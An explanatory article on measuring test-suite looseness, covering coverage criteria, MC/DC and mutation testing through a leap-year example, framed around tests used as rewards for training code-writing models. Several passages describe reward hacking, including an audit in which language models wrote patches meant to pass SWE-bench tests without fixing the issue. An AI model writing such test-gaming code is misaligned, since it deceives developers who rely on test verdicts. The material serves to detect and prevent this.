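# How tightly tests constrain code: coverage, mutation testing and differential testing as measures

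## Test suites as checks that can accept wrong programs

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking its behaviour against a specification. The specification describes what the program should do, and may be a formal document, a paragraph of instructions or a bug report. A test suite is a set of inputs with checks on the outputs, and a program passes if every check holds. Most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone could run, so a suite samples only a few. It therefore accepts correct programs along with any incorrect program that behaves correctly on the sampled inputs. This long-standing problem matters more now that AI developers use tests to train models that write code, because the training favours any code that passes, whether or not it is correct.

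Engineers can estimate how much a test suite leaves unchecked in several ways. Coverage records which parts of the code the tests execute. Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and treats a difference in behaviour as a sign of a fault. A more direct method is to collect wrong programs and run the suite on them. Whether any of these measures predicts which wrong programs a suite will accept is an empirical question, and answering it requires exact definitions.

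### A leap-year function and two suites

The following Python function checks whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400.

```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y % 400 == 0: return True
    if y % 100 == 0: return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

The input domain is the years 1 to 2400, which is small enough to check completely. Suite A has three checks: 2000 gives True, 1900 gives False, and 2023 gives False. Suite B adds a fourth check, that 2024 gives True.

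If the last line is changed to `return False`, the program still passes suite A. It returns True for 2000 at the first line and False for 1900 at the second, as before, and the new last line correctly returns False for 2023. The program is now wrong for every year divisible by 4 but not by 100. There are 600 − 24 = 576 such years between 1 and 2400, or 24% of the domain.

The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a literature review that also uses leap years as its example, separates the oracle from the input, the program and the output, and calls it the difficult part. Someone has to establish that 1900 was not a leap year before a test can check for it. In suites A and B the oracle is a stored expected value. It can also be an assertion, which states a condition that the output must meet. One of the review's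 examples is that any year the function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A function that returns False for every year never violates this condition, so it would pass the assertion on all 2400 years.

A third kind of oracle is a reference solution, a program that the testers take to be correct. With `is_leap` as the reference, anyone can generate the expected answer for any year. The verdict is only as reliable as the reference, and some references contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports mistakes in 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python tasks.

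### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes the suite, and a false rejection is a correct program that fails it. Papers on model training usually call these "false positives" and "false negatives".

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines two related terms against a ground truth that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. These definitions apply to particular runs of a program, so a suite of sound checks can still accept a wrong program. All three expected values in suite A are correct, so each check is sound, but the suite accepts a program that fails on 576 years because the suite tests too few inputs. Adding inputs would not fix the divisibility assertion, because the oracle itself is too weak.

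The tests used to train models often accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks drawn from GitHub issues, each with the tests that accompanied the original fix. In one task from the pandas library, a patch passed every test but ignored a parameter named `into`. In a task from the DVC project, the test relied on a private method and a private flag that the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix without them would fail. Of the 2,001 tasks whose checks the audit judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects a correct fix. Of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong.

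A patch counted as a false acceptance only if two language models labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix. This rule misses incomplete fixes, and another 37.3% of the passing patches remained undetermined, so 26.1% is probably too low. The 55% figure is less certain because it depends on a model's opinion of whether an alternative fix was a reasonable reading of the issue.

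Carefully maintained suites also accept wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined human submissions to 106 problems from AtCoder, a competitive programming site, and found 589 buggy programs, across 74 of the problems, that the official suites had accepted. For *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, researchers audited the tasks and then regraded 1,890 stored programs with the old and the corrected suites. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The total number of passes rose by only four, so the overall pass rate hardly changed.

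### Tests as a reward

Reinforcement learning uses these verdicts as a training signal. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several programs for the same task, and a harness runs each one against the task's tests. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and an update to the model then makes the rewarded programs more probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this, subtracts the group's mean reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, each of those two scores about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the group contributes nothing to the update. Some pipelines instead use the fraction of tests passed as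 the reward, and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares this scheme with the all-or-nothing reward. With the fractional reward, the leap-year program that ends in `return False` would get 0.75 from suite B, even though suite B rejects it.

A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time the policy writes it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls the result "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". Random errors in the reward, by contrast, tend to average out over many attempts. How much harm a false acceptance does depends on whether the policy ever writes that program. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate, and in particular whether the policy can learn to trigger them. An assessment of a suite therefore has to consider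 which wrong programs the policy will write.

### The false-acceptance rate and the population behind it

Let D be a population of wrong programs for a task, with some probability attached to each, and let T be a test suite. The false-acceptance rate of T relative to D is

α_D(T) = the probability that a program drawn from D passes T.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses the same ratio, the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts, to measure checkers before training.

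A suite's incompleteness depends on the choice of D, and the leap-year function shows how much. A function from 2400 years to True or False has 2^2400 possible behaviours, all but one of them wrong. If D gives each wrong behaviour the same probability, α_D(A) is almost exactly 0.125, because each of A's three checks rejects about half of the wrong behaviours that remain. The fourth check in B brings α_D(B) down to about 0.0625. If D instead contains only the program that ends in `return False`, α_D(A) is 1 and α_D(B) is 0. The first choice of D makes both suites look fairly tight, but it consists almost entirely of functions that nobody would write.

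Because suite B contains all of suite A's checks, it can never accept a program that A rejects, so α_D(B) is at most α_D(A) for every population D. Adding checks can also increase the number of false rejections, and can never reduce it. When neither suite contains the other, the order can flip with D, and this happens in practice. Zhang compared the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, with the tests added by MBPP+, an extension with about a hundred more per task. On 313 of 378 tasks, the original and added tests had no input in common. The larger set is very likely tighter against most populations, but this is not guaranteed for all of them.

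The wrong share among accepted programs is the fraction of passing programs that are wrong. It differs from α because it depends on how good the policy is as well as on the tests. Suppose a suite never rejects a correct program and has α = 0.2 for the policy's wrong answers. If 60 of every 100 programs are wrong, 12 wrong programs and 40 correct ones pass, so the wrong share is 23%. If a weaker policy writes 90 wrong programs in 100, 18 wrong programs and 10 correct ones pass, so the wrong share is 64% with the same suite and the same α. The 26.1% that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym is a wrong share for patches from one model with nine billion parameters.

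The methods for judging suites differ largely in the D they adopt, often without saying so. Mutation testing draws on mutants, copies of a reference program with one small deliberate change each. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, define the mutation score as the number of killed mutants, those that make at least one test fail, divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so it is not wrong and no test can kill it. With N non-equivalent mutants, of which the suite kills K, let D pick each of the N with equal probability. A mutant passes the suite exactly when it survives, so

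α_D(T) = (N − K) / N = 1 − K/N,

and the score, adjusted in this way for equivalent mutants, is 1 − α_D(T). A suite that kills 40 out of 50 has a score of 0.8 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.2 for that population.

The equality holds only if every non-equivalent mutant is wrong, which is not always the case. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) describes mutants that behave differently from the original program and still satisfy its specification. For example, if the task is to return any shortest route between two towns, a mutant may return a different route of the same length and still be correct. This cannot happen with leap years, because the specification allows only one answer for each input.

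Other researchers take D from collections of real programmers' bugs, such as Defects4J for Java. More recent work uses wrong programs written by language models, either ordinary failed attempts or patches written deliberately to pass the tests. Coverage is not defined relative to any population of wrong programs, which is part of why it is hard to interpret.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much the population of candidate programs matters on real test suites. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that counts a patch as correct if the project's tests pass, and had a language model write patches meant to pass without solving the issue. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the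 same prompt and tests, 28, 29 and 28 tasks did so in three runs, an average of 57.8%. Rajan concludes that such a rate "describes the tests and the attacker together".

The percentages in that experiment count tasks with at least one accepted patch, so they rise with the number of attempts. Pooling the three Sonnet 5.5 runs gives 35 tasks out of 49. A patch may also differ from the reference on an input that the issue never discusses, which doesn't necessarily make the patch wrong. A difference on an input that the issue states is stronger evidence of a wrong fix, and it appeared on only 21.8% of tasks.

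### What a measure would have to do before training

A developer who assembles training tasks wants to find loose suites before spending the computing budget. The measure has to be cheap, because every task has its own suite and SWE-Gym alone holds 2,438 tasks. Rajan's attacks and checks on the 49 tasks cost $14.36 in model fees. At that rate, covering all of SWE-Gym would cost about $700 plus machine time. That is affordable, but a single pass of this kind tests each suite against only a few patches.

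The measure also has to rank suites correctly by how loose they are. A developer choosing which suites to strengthen or drop can use a score that is off by a constant factor, as long as the ranking is right. A measure that gave suites A and B the same score would miss the one check that separates a correct function from one that is wrong on 576 years.

The hardest requirement to meet is that D be the set of wrong programs the optimizer will submit, because nobody has seen those programs before training. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires a suite to expose the failures of plausible incorrect programs, and which programs are plausible depends on who writes them. A developer can sample wrong answers from the model before training, but D changes each time the policy is updated. Gupta and Joshi note that almost every published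 error rate for a checker comes from a fixed set of outputs. In one case from their survey, the share of wrong outputs rejected by a checker that worked without a reference answer fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. That checker was not a test suite, and a suite's verdict on a given program never changes, but its false-acceptance rate can still rise during training if the policy's mistakes move towards inputs that the suite does not test.

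## Coverage: which parts of the code the tests execute

A single run of the suite on one program is enough to compute coverage, which makes it the cheapest of the measures.

Coverage.py, a tool for Python programs, works in three phases. While the tests run, the Python interpreter notifies the tool of each line it executes, and the tool stores the line number. For branches, it stores pairs of line numbers, so (2, 3) means that execution went from line 2 to line 3. The tool then finds the executable lines from a table of line numbers in the compiled program, and the possible branches from the syntax tree of the source code. Finally, it compares these with the lines and branches that ran and reports the result. It does not record the values that the program computed or whether a test checked them.

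### Statements, branches and conditions

The two most common criteria are simple ratios:

statement coverage = statements executed / executable statements

branch coverage = decision outcomes taken / all decision outcomes

Many tools count lines instead of statements. In the leap-year function, each `if` shares a line with its `return`, so a single test on the year 2023 reaches every line. Line coverage is therefore 100%, although two of the five statements never run. Branch coverage is 50%, because each `if` has two outcomes, true and false, even without an `else`, and the test produces only one of them. With branch measurement on, Coverage.py combines lines and branch outcomes into one percentage, here (4 + 2) / (4 + 4) = 75%. The four lines include the `def` line, which runs when Python loads the file.

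Avionics engineers use a stricter criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain it for software that needs approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration. A decision is a whole Boolean expression, such as `A or B`, and its conditions are the parts without Boolean operators, here A and B. MC/DC requires every decision and every condition to come out both true and false. For each condition, the tests must also show that it can change the decision on its own. As a score, this last requirement is

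MC/DC = conditions shown to affect their decision independently / all conditions

DO-178B, the guidance that the tutorial explains, requires MC/DC for the most critical software (level A), decision coverage for levels A and B, and statement coverage for levels A to C.

The table applies the criteria to `if A or B:`, with T and F for the values of A and B. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, and the 15 that differ from `A or B` are wrong. The last column counts the wrong functions that agree with `A or B` on all the tests.

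| Criterion | Tests that satisfy it | Wrong functions accepted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | TF | 7 | always true |
| Decision coverage | TF, FF | 3 | `A` |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | 1 | `A xor B` |
| Every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | 0 | none |

Testing every combination of n independent inputs takes 2^n tests, whereas MC/DC usually needs about n + 1. Some airborne software contains decisions with 36 or more conditions. Running all combinations of 36 inputs at 100 tests per second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Most decisions are much simpler. Of the 20,256 Boolean expressions that Hayhurst and colleagues list from five airborne systems, 81% have a single condition, and for those MC/DC is the same as decision coverage.

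Full MC/DC implies full decision coverage, which implies full branch coverage, which implies full statement coverage, leaving aside unreachable code and exception handlers. The reverse implications don't hold. The implications apply only at 100%, so a suite with 90% branch coverage can have more or less than 90% statement coverage.

### Full coverage of the leap-year function

Suite A checks 2000, 1900 and 2023. The first `if` condition is true for 2000 and false for the other two years. The second is true for 1900 and false for 2023, so 2023 reaches the last line. Suite A therefore executes all five statements and takes all four branch outcomes, but the program that ends in `return False` still passes.

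The last line, `return y % 4 == 0`, computes a true or false value but doesn't choose which line runs next, so branch coverage ignores it. CAST's *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002), a position paper by certification specialists from aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada, recommends treating any Boolean expression as a decision, wherever it appears. Under that definition, the leap-year function has six outcomes, and suite A takes five of them (83%). The missing outcome needs a year such as 2024, which suite B adds.

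CAST worried that developers could otherwise move their logic out of the `if` statements and so reduce the testing required of them. The leap-year function is easy to rewrite in this way:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

Any single test now gives full statement coverage, and the code has no branches to miss. MC/DC is much more demanding because the expression has three conditions. The years 2023 and 2024 differ only in the first condition, 2024 and 1900 only in the second, and 1900 and 2000 only in the third. The result changes within each pair. These four years make up suite B. Suite A lacks 2024, so it has no pair of years that isolates the second condition.

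### What full coverage leaves unchecked

If someone deletes the expected values from suite A, so that it only calls the function on three years, coverage is still 100%, but the suite now accepts any program that doesn't crash on those years. In *Checked coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) found a real example in Jaxen, a Java library. One test ran a parser on a list of inputs and executed 83% of the parser's statements, but didn't check what the parser returned.

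They proposed counting a statement only if it contributes to a value that a test checks. Their tool records a run of the suite, starts from each assertion and works backwards. It finds the statements that produced the checked value, then the statements that produced the inputs to those, along with the conditions that caused them to run. The result is called a dynamic backward slice, and the score is

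checked coverage = statements on a slice from at least one check / statements that could be on a slice

In one example of checked coverage, a test asserts the result of a method that returns the larger of two numbers. The method has six statements that could be on a slice. The test executes five of them, because the sixth is in the branch it doesn't take. One of those five increments a counter that no assertion reads, so checked coverage is four out of six, or 67%. Checked coverage for the Jaxen parser is 0%.

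Schuler and Zeller measured seven open-source Java projects and found that checked coverage was lower than statement coverage in all of them. In Commons-Lang, for example, it was 73% against 99%. The largest gap, 28% against 94% in XStream, arose because the tool couldn't follow values through a class that writes directly to memory. They also deleted assertions at random. With 75% of the assertions gone, checked coverage fell by an average of 36% and the mutation score by 29%, while statement coverage fell least. This is good evidence that checked coverage responds to missing assertions, but weak evidence about how well it reflects a test suite's ability to find faults, since the measure is calculated from the assertions.

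A weak assertion also raises checked coverage. Adding a check that the parser's result is not null raised the parser's checked coverage from 0% to 65%, although a wrong result would pass that check as long as it was not null. Suite A already has full checked coverage, because every statement in the function helps to determine a return value that the suite checks. *Where Tests Fall Short* by Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2025) compares several ways of finding statements that tests execute but don't check.

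A second gap is that missing code doesn't lower coverage, which is a percentage of the code that exists. A programmer who knows only that every fourth year is a leap year might write `return y % 4 == 0` and test it on 2023 and 2024. Those two tests give full MC/DC, but the function is wrong for the 18 years up to 2400 that are divisible by 100 but not by 400. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against deriving tests from the code for this reason. In their process, engineers write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests didn't reach.

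The third gap is that tests can meet a coverage criterion without using the values, such as those near a boundary, that would expose a mistake. In the tutorial's example, a requirement specifies `x <= 5000`. The inputs −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, yet a program that mistakenly compares x with 500 would pass both tests. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below the boundary, on it and just above it. Suite B has the same gap, despite full coverage by every criterion above. If the first line of the leap-year function tests `y == 2000` instead of `y % 400 == 0`, the function still passes suite B but is wrong for 400, 800, 1200, 1600 and 2400.

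Some coverage targets are also impossible to reach. If a programmer adds `if y % 200 == 0: return True` after the second line, the new condition can never be true, because the function has already returned for any such year. Branch coverage then can't exceed five out of six. Programmers often write branches like this deliberately, to catch situations that should never arise. Similarly, the three conditions in the one-line version have eight combinations of values, but only four can occur, since a year divisible by 400 is also divisible by 100, and a year divisible by 100 is also divisible by 4. No algorithm can identify every unreachable branch in every program, so a score of 90% may mean that tests are missing or that the suite has reached the maximum.

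### Coverage of the reference and of the submitted program

Before training, a developer can measure coverage only on the reference solution, and the policy's programs may branch quite differently. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that different engineers write different but equivalent code for the same requirement. A suite that checks only that 2023 gives False covers half of the branches in the three-line leap-year function and all of the one-line version. The suite accepts the same programs whichever version is measured, so the difference in coverage doesn't reflect how strict the suite is as a reward.

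A suite with high coverage of the reference can also leave code in a submission untested. Suppose the policy writes the correct function but puts `if y > 2100: return False` at the top. Suite B accepts this program, which is wrong for the 73 leap years from 2104 to 2400. Measuring coverage of the submission would reveal the problem, because no test executes the new `return`. A training pipeline could run a coverage tool on every rewarded program to find such code, though it would also flag correct programs with defensive checks. It would still miss the program that ends in `return False`, since suite A covers that program completely.

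Coverage can itself be a reward, for models that write tests. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a small model to write unit tests for given correct solutions. A test that ran and passed earned its branch coverage of the solution, c, between 0 and 1, and a test that crashed or gave a wrong expected value received a penalty. With this reward the model favoured routine inputs and overlooked many boundary conditions. Shi and colleagues replaced c with

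(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

which puts more of the reward on the last branches. With α = 3, for instance, going from 90% to 100% coverage is worth 0.27 instead of 0.10. They report more balanced suites as a result. The formula still gives nothing for a second input on a branch that the test already covers, so it doesn't directly reward testing on both sides of a boundary within one branch.

### Model-written suites with nearly full coverage

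Language models now write tests that execute almost all the code under test, which makes coverage a poor way to compare suites. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark. Ten model configurations from four providers wrote a suite for every class with each of four prompts, giving 4,000 suites, and the benchmark supplied 100 human-written ones. The study scored only suites that completed mutation testing, which left 2,099 of the model-written suites for the main analysis.

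Median line coverage was 100% for each of the 40 combinations of model and prompt, while mean mutation scores ranged from 84.3% to 96.2%. Across the suites, mutation score correlated at 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage, so each coverage measure accounts for only about 1% of the variation in mutation scores.

Part of the reason is that coverage hardly varied, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. Three of the four prompts explicitly asked for high or full coverage. Coverage might still be informative among suites ranging from 20% to 100%. The correlations also concern mutants, so they don't show how coverage relates to the detection of real faults. But a developer whose suites all come from current models has the same practical problem, because most of those suites will have nearly the same coverage.

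The results are more mixed at the low end. The combination with the lowest mean line coverage (89.3%) also had the lowest mean mutation score (84.3%). The combination with the lowest mean branch coverage (79.7%) had a mean mutation score of 95.0%, but only 15 of its suites ran.

### What uncovered code establishes

If no test executes a statement, the policy can write anything there without changing any test's result, as long as the program still loads. In the leap-year function, a suite that checks only 2023 never reaches the first `return`. A program that returns False there still passes, though it is wrong for all six years divisible by 400.

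This gives a lower bound on the false-acceptance rate. Let u be the share of wrong programs in D that differ from the reference only in statements that no test executes. Then α_D(T) ≥ u. If u is 30%, the suite accepts at least 30% of the wrong programs, however good its assertions are. With full coverage, u is zero, so the bound is consistent with any false-acceptance rate.

A developer can therefore use coverage as a first filter by running each task's tests on its reference solution and inspecting the lines that never ran. Some will be unreachable, and so harmless. Others will need a new test. The rest will contain behaviour missing from the task description, and the developer has to decide whether a correct solution needs it.

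## Mutation testing: which small changes the tests reject

A mutation score depends on what the tests check as well as what they execute, so deleting a suite's expected values lowers the score but not statement or branch coverage.

### The procedure

Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, a review of the method, trace it to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The basic procedure has these steps:

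1. Run the suite on the original program and confirm that every test passes. If one fails, the tester has to fix the program or the test before going on.
2. Create the mutants. A mutation operator is a rule for changing code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The tool applies each operator wherever it fits, and makes one change per mutant.
3. Run the tests on each mutant. Once a test fails, that mutant is dead and the tool can skip the remaining tests for it.
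4. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of mutants. This is the mutation score.
5. Look at the survivors. Most are either equivalent to the original or evidence that a test is missing.

When a developer measures the tests for a training task, the original program is the reference solution.

Some mutants don't compile, and the tool drops them. Others loop forever, so the tool stops them after a time limit and usually counts them as killed.

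Common mutation operators change a comparison, an arithmetic operator, a logical connective or a constant, replace a return value, or delete a statement. Mothra, a widely known tool for Fortran programs, had 22 operators. Offutt and Untch report that five of them measured tests almost as thoroughly as the full set, with a quarter of the computation for small programs and as little as a fiftieth for larger ones. The five covered arithmetic, comparisons, logical connectives, absolute values and inserted unary operators such as a minus sign. For *MIST-RL* (2026), which rewards a test-writing model for killing mutants, Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a Python tool with six groups of operators. The operators determine which wrong programs a test suite is scored against, so two tools can give the same suite different scores.

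### Eleven mutants of the leap-year function

Each mutant below changes a comparison, a constant or a return value in the three-line leap-year function. The third column shows how many years from 1 to 2400 the mutant gets wrong. The last column lists the tests in suite B that kill it. Suite A is suite B without the 2024 test.

| Line | Change | Wrong years | Killed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `==` to `!=` | 1824 | 2000, 1900, 2023 |
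| 1 | `return True` to `return False` | 6 | 2000 |
| 1 | 400 to 401 | 10 | 2000 |
| 1 | `==` to `<=` | 0 | none |
| 2 | `==` to `!=` | 594 | 1900, 2024 |
| 2 | `return False` to `return True` | 18 | 1900 |
| 2 | 100 to 101 | 23 | 1900 |
| 3 | `==` to `!=` | 2376 | 2023, 2024 |
| 3 | returns True | 1800 | 2023 |
| 3 | returns False | 576 | 2024 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 840 | 2024 |

Suite A kills eight of the 11 mutants. The last two mutants in the table survive because they give wrong answers for 2024 but not for any year in suite A. The third survivor is the `<=` mutant on line 1. In Python, the remainder after division by 400 is never negative, so "at most zero" means the same as "equal to zero" and the mutant is equivalent to the original code.

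There are three common ways to turn these counts into a score:

raw score = killed / all mutants = 8/11 = 73%

adjusted score = killed / non-equivalent mutants = 8/10 = 80%

covered-only score = killed / mutants that the tests execute = 8/11 = 73%

Suite B kills all ten non-equivalent mutants, so its adjusted score is 100%. Its raw score is 91%, the highest any suite can get on these mutants by checking behaviour.

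The covered-only score is useful for judging how well tests check the code they reach, but it is a poor way to compare suites. Take a suite whose only test checks that 2000 gives True. The function returns at line 1, so the test executes only the four mutants on that line, and it kills three of them. The covered-only score is 75%, slightly above suite A's, although the suite accepts a function that returns True for every year. Its raw score is 3/11, or 27%. Comparing published mutation scores therefore requires knowing which mutants each denominator includes.

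### What a test needs to kill a mutant

A test must meet three conditions to kill a mutant. It must reach the changed code, the change must alter the program's state (its variables, or which line runs next), and the altered state must affect an output that the test checks. Offutt and Untch call these conditions reachability, necessity and sufficiency, and more recent papers call them reach, infect and propagate.

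One mutant returns False on line 3. The years 2000 and 1900 never reach that line. The year 2023 does, but the original code also computes False there. Only 2024 meets all three conditions.

A test can also meet every condition except the last. If line 2 has `!=` in place of `==`, the mutant returns False at line 2 for the year 2023, whereas the original goes on to line 3 and returns False there. The result is the same, so the test passes.

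Weak mutation, which Howden (1982) proposed, drops the last condition. The tool compares the states of the mutant and the original just after the changed code, then stops. Offutt and Untch report that this cuts running time by at least half and leads to tests that are almost as effective. But weak mutation does not measure the tests' checks, which is a serious drawback when judging a test suite as a reward. If suite A lost its expected values, its ordinary score would fall from 73% to zero, but its weak mutation score would not change.

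### Equivalent mutants

Running a leap-year mutant and its original on all 2400 years settles whether they are equivalent, but no method can decide equivalence for every program. Suppose a tool could always decide whether a mutant is equivalent to its original. Take any program P, and write a function that runs P and then returns 0. Changing the 0 to 1 gives a mutant. If P eventually stops, the two functions return different values. If P runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. We could therefore use the tool to determine whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

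The same limit applies to writing tests. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues point out in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980) that an automatic method for producing a suite that kills every non-equivalent mutant would also decide equivalence, because any mutant that survived the suite would be equivalent. So no tool can guarantee an adjusted score of 100%, or even compute the adjusted score exactly, for every program.

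One partial remedy is to compile each mutant and discard it if its machine code is identical to the original's, as Papadakis, Jia and colleagues do in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*. Programs with identical machine code behave identically, so this method never discards a killable mutant. It discarded more than 7% of all mutants from six large C programs. In 18 smaller programs, it found about 30% of the equivalent mutants that other researchers had already identified by hand.

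The technique works because an optimizing compiler often reduces two versions of the same calculation to the same instructions, but the standard Java compiler does little optimization. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that two versions of the technique found only 3.3% and 5.1% of the equivalent mutants in Java programs. The paper's own tool found about 29% by looking for patterns in the source code, such as a comparison whose result follows from the range of values a variable can take. On 1.19 million mutants from 19 projects, the tool took 325 seconds and the compiler technique took 2,938 hours. The `<=` mutant of the leap-year function fits the value-range pattern. Comparing compiled Python code would miss it, because the standard Python compiler translates `==` and `<=` into different instructions.

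The share of mutants that are equivalent depends on the program and the mutation operators. Kushigian and colleagues judged 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand and estimated a median rate of 2.97%, with projects ranging from 1.84% to 5.24%. *How Hard Does Mutation Analysis Have to Be, Anyway?*, by Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues, collects earlier estimates for other programs and tools, which range from 2% to 50%. Even a low overall rate can mean that many of the survivors are equivalent. If 5% of mutants are equivalent and the suite kills 80% of all mutants, a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. In the leap-year example, one survivor in three is equivalent.

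Judging by hand whether mutants are equivalent is slow and error-prone. Kushigian and colleagues needed about five minutes per mutant, and over 160 hours in total. In a 1980 study described by Papadakis and colleagues, testers judged 25 equivalent and 25 killable mutants and were right about 80% of the time. In 8% of cases they called a killable mutant equivalent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) treats this as the worse mistake, since it removes a mutant that could have led to a useful test. If a tester makes this mistake with the `return False` mutant on line 3, suite A's adjusted score rises from 80% to 89% (8/9), and the tester loses one of the two clues that the suite lacks a test for 2024.

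It takes less work to run the mutant and the original on random inputs and treat them as equivalent if they never differ. Gopinath and colleagues calculate that 9,604 random inputs are enough to expose, 95% of the time, any mutant that differs from the original on at least 1% of inputs. In fact 299 are enough, because the chance that n random inputs all miss such a mutant is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The main weakness is the 1% threshold. The mutant that returns False on line 1 is wrong for only six years in 2400, or 0.25%. About 47% of the time, 299 random years would all miss it, and a developer who trusted the check would discard a mutant that breaks the 400-year rule.

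Many researchers accept some error in identifying equivalent mutants. *Cerebro* (2021), a study of how to select the most useful mutants, counts a mutant as equivalent if it survives both the developers' tests and those from several automatic test generators. This approximation is good only when those tests are strong, and a developer auditing a reward suite doesn't know whether its tests are.

Equivalent mutants matter less when the goal is only to write better tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes tests to kill surviving mutants, and engineers review the tests without seeing the mutants. A test that kills a mutant proves that the mutant is not equivalent. Equivalent mutants therefore waste only computing time, and another language model filters some of them out beforehand. They are still a problem for ranking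 the test suites of many training tasks, because their number varies from task to task. In a function with 11 mutants, one equivalent mutant lowers the highest possible raw score by about nine percentage points.

A suite can also kill an equivalent mutant by checking something other than behaviour. A test that compares the source code with the reference solution, character by character, would kill all 11 mutants and get a raw score of 100%, but it would also reject every other correct program. The DVC test that depended on a private method and flag had a milder form of this fault. Mutation scores don't count false rejections, so a developer who selects suites by score may favour tests that are too strict.

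### Redundant mutants and inflated scores

Equivalent mutants lower a raw score, and redundant mutants usually raise it. If a tool generates ten identical copies of an easily killed mutant, one test kills all ten, and the score counts ten successes instead of one. *Mutation Analysis* (2022), a paper on using mutants to compare fuzzers (programs that generate test inputs automatically), also describes the opposite effect, in which no test kills the copies and the score counts one gap as ten.

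Researchers also remove mutants that are not copies but are redundant, because any tests that kill the remaining mutants also kill them. Mutant A subsumes mutant B if at least one test kills A and every test that kills A also kills B. The mutant that returns False on line 1 is wrong for the six years divisible by 400. The mutant that changes 400 to 401 is wrong for those six years and also for 401, 802, 1203 and 2005. Any test that kills the `return False` mutant therefore kills the 401 mutant too, so the 401 mutant is redundant.

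Applying this rule to all ten non-equivalent mutants leaves five:

- line 1 returns False
- line 2 returns True
- line 3 returns True
- line 3 returns False
- line 3 has 5 in place of 4

Suite A kills the first three, so its score is 3/5, or 60%. It has now scored 73%, 80% and 60%, with the same two gaps each time.

Redundant mutants can easily change the usual scores. Adding an operator that deletes statements, for example, creates three more mutants. Without line 1, the function returns False for years divisible by 400, just as the `return False` mutant does. Without line 2, it behaves the same as the mutant that returns True there. Without line 3, it returns nothing for most years, and the check on 2023 fails. Suite A kills all three, so its adjusted score rises from 8/10 to 11/13, or 85%, although the suite is unchanged. The score without redundant mutants stays at 60%.

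Redundant mutants are common in real programs. Papadakis and colleagues found that 21% of the mutants from their six large C programs compiled to the same code as another mutant. Kushigian and colleagues cite a simulation in which a suite that was 20% complete could reach a mutation score of 80% or more. A mutation score can therefore overstate how complete a suite is.

Finding redundant mutants exactly takes a lot of computation. In practice, tools work out subsumption from the tests they have, so the result depends on those tests. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) calls this version dynamic. With only the four tests in suite B, the last two mutants in the table look interchangeable because 2024 kills both. Treating them as one leaves four mutants and changes suite A's score to 3/4. Testing the year 2020 would show that they differ, because it kills the mutant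 that returns False but not the one that tests divisibility by 5. *Mutant reduction evaluation* (2021) adds that a tool must run every mutant on every test to learn which mutants it could have skipped. To avoid this, the paper uses coverage as an approximation.

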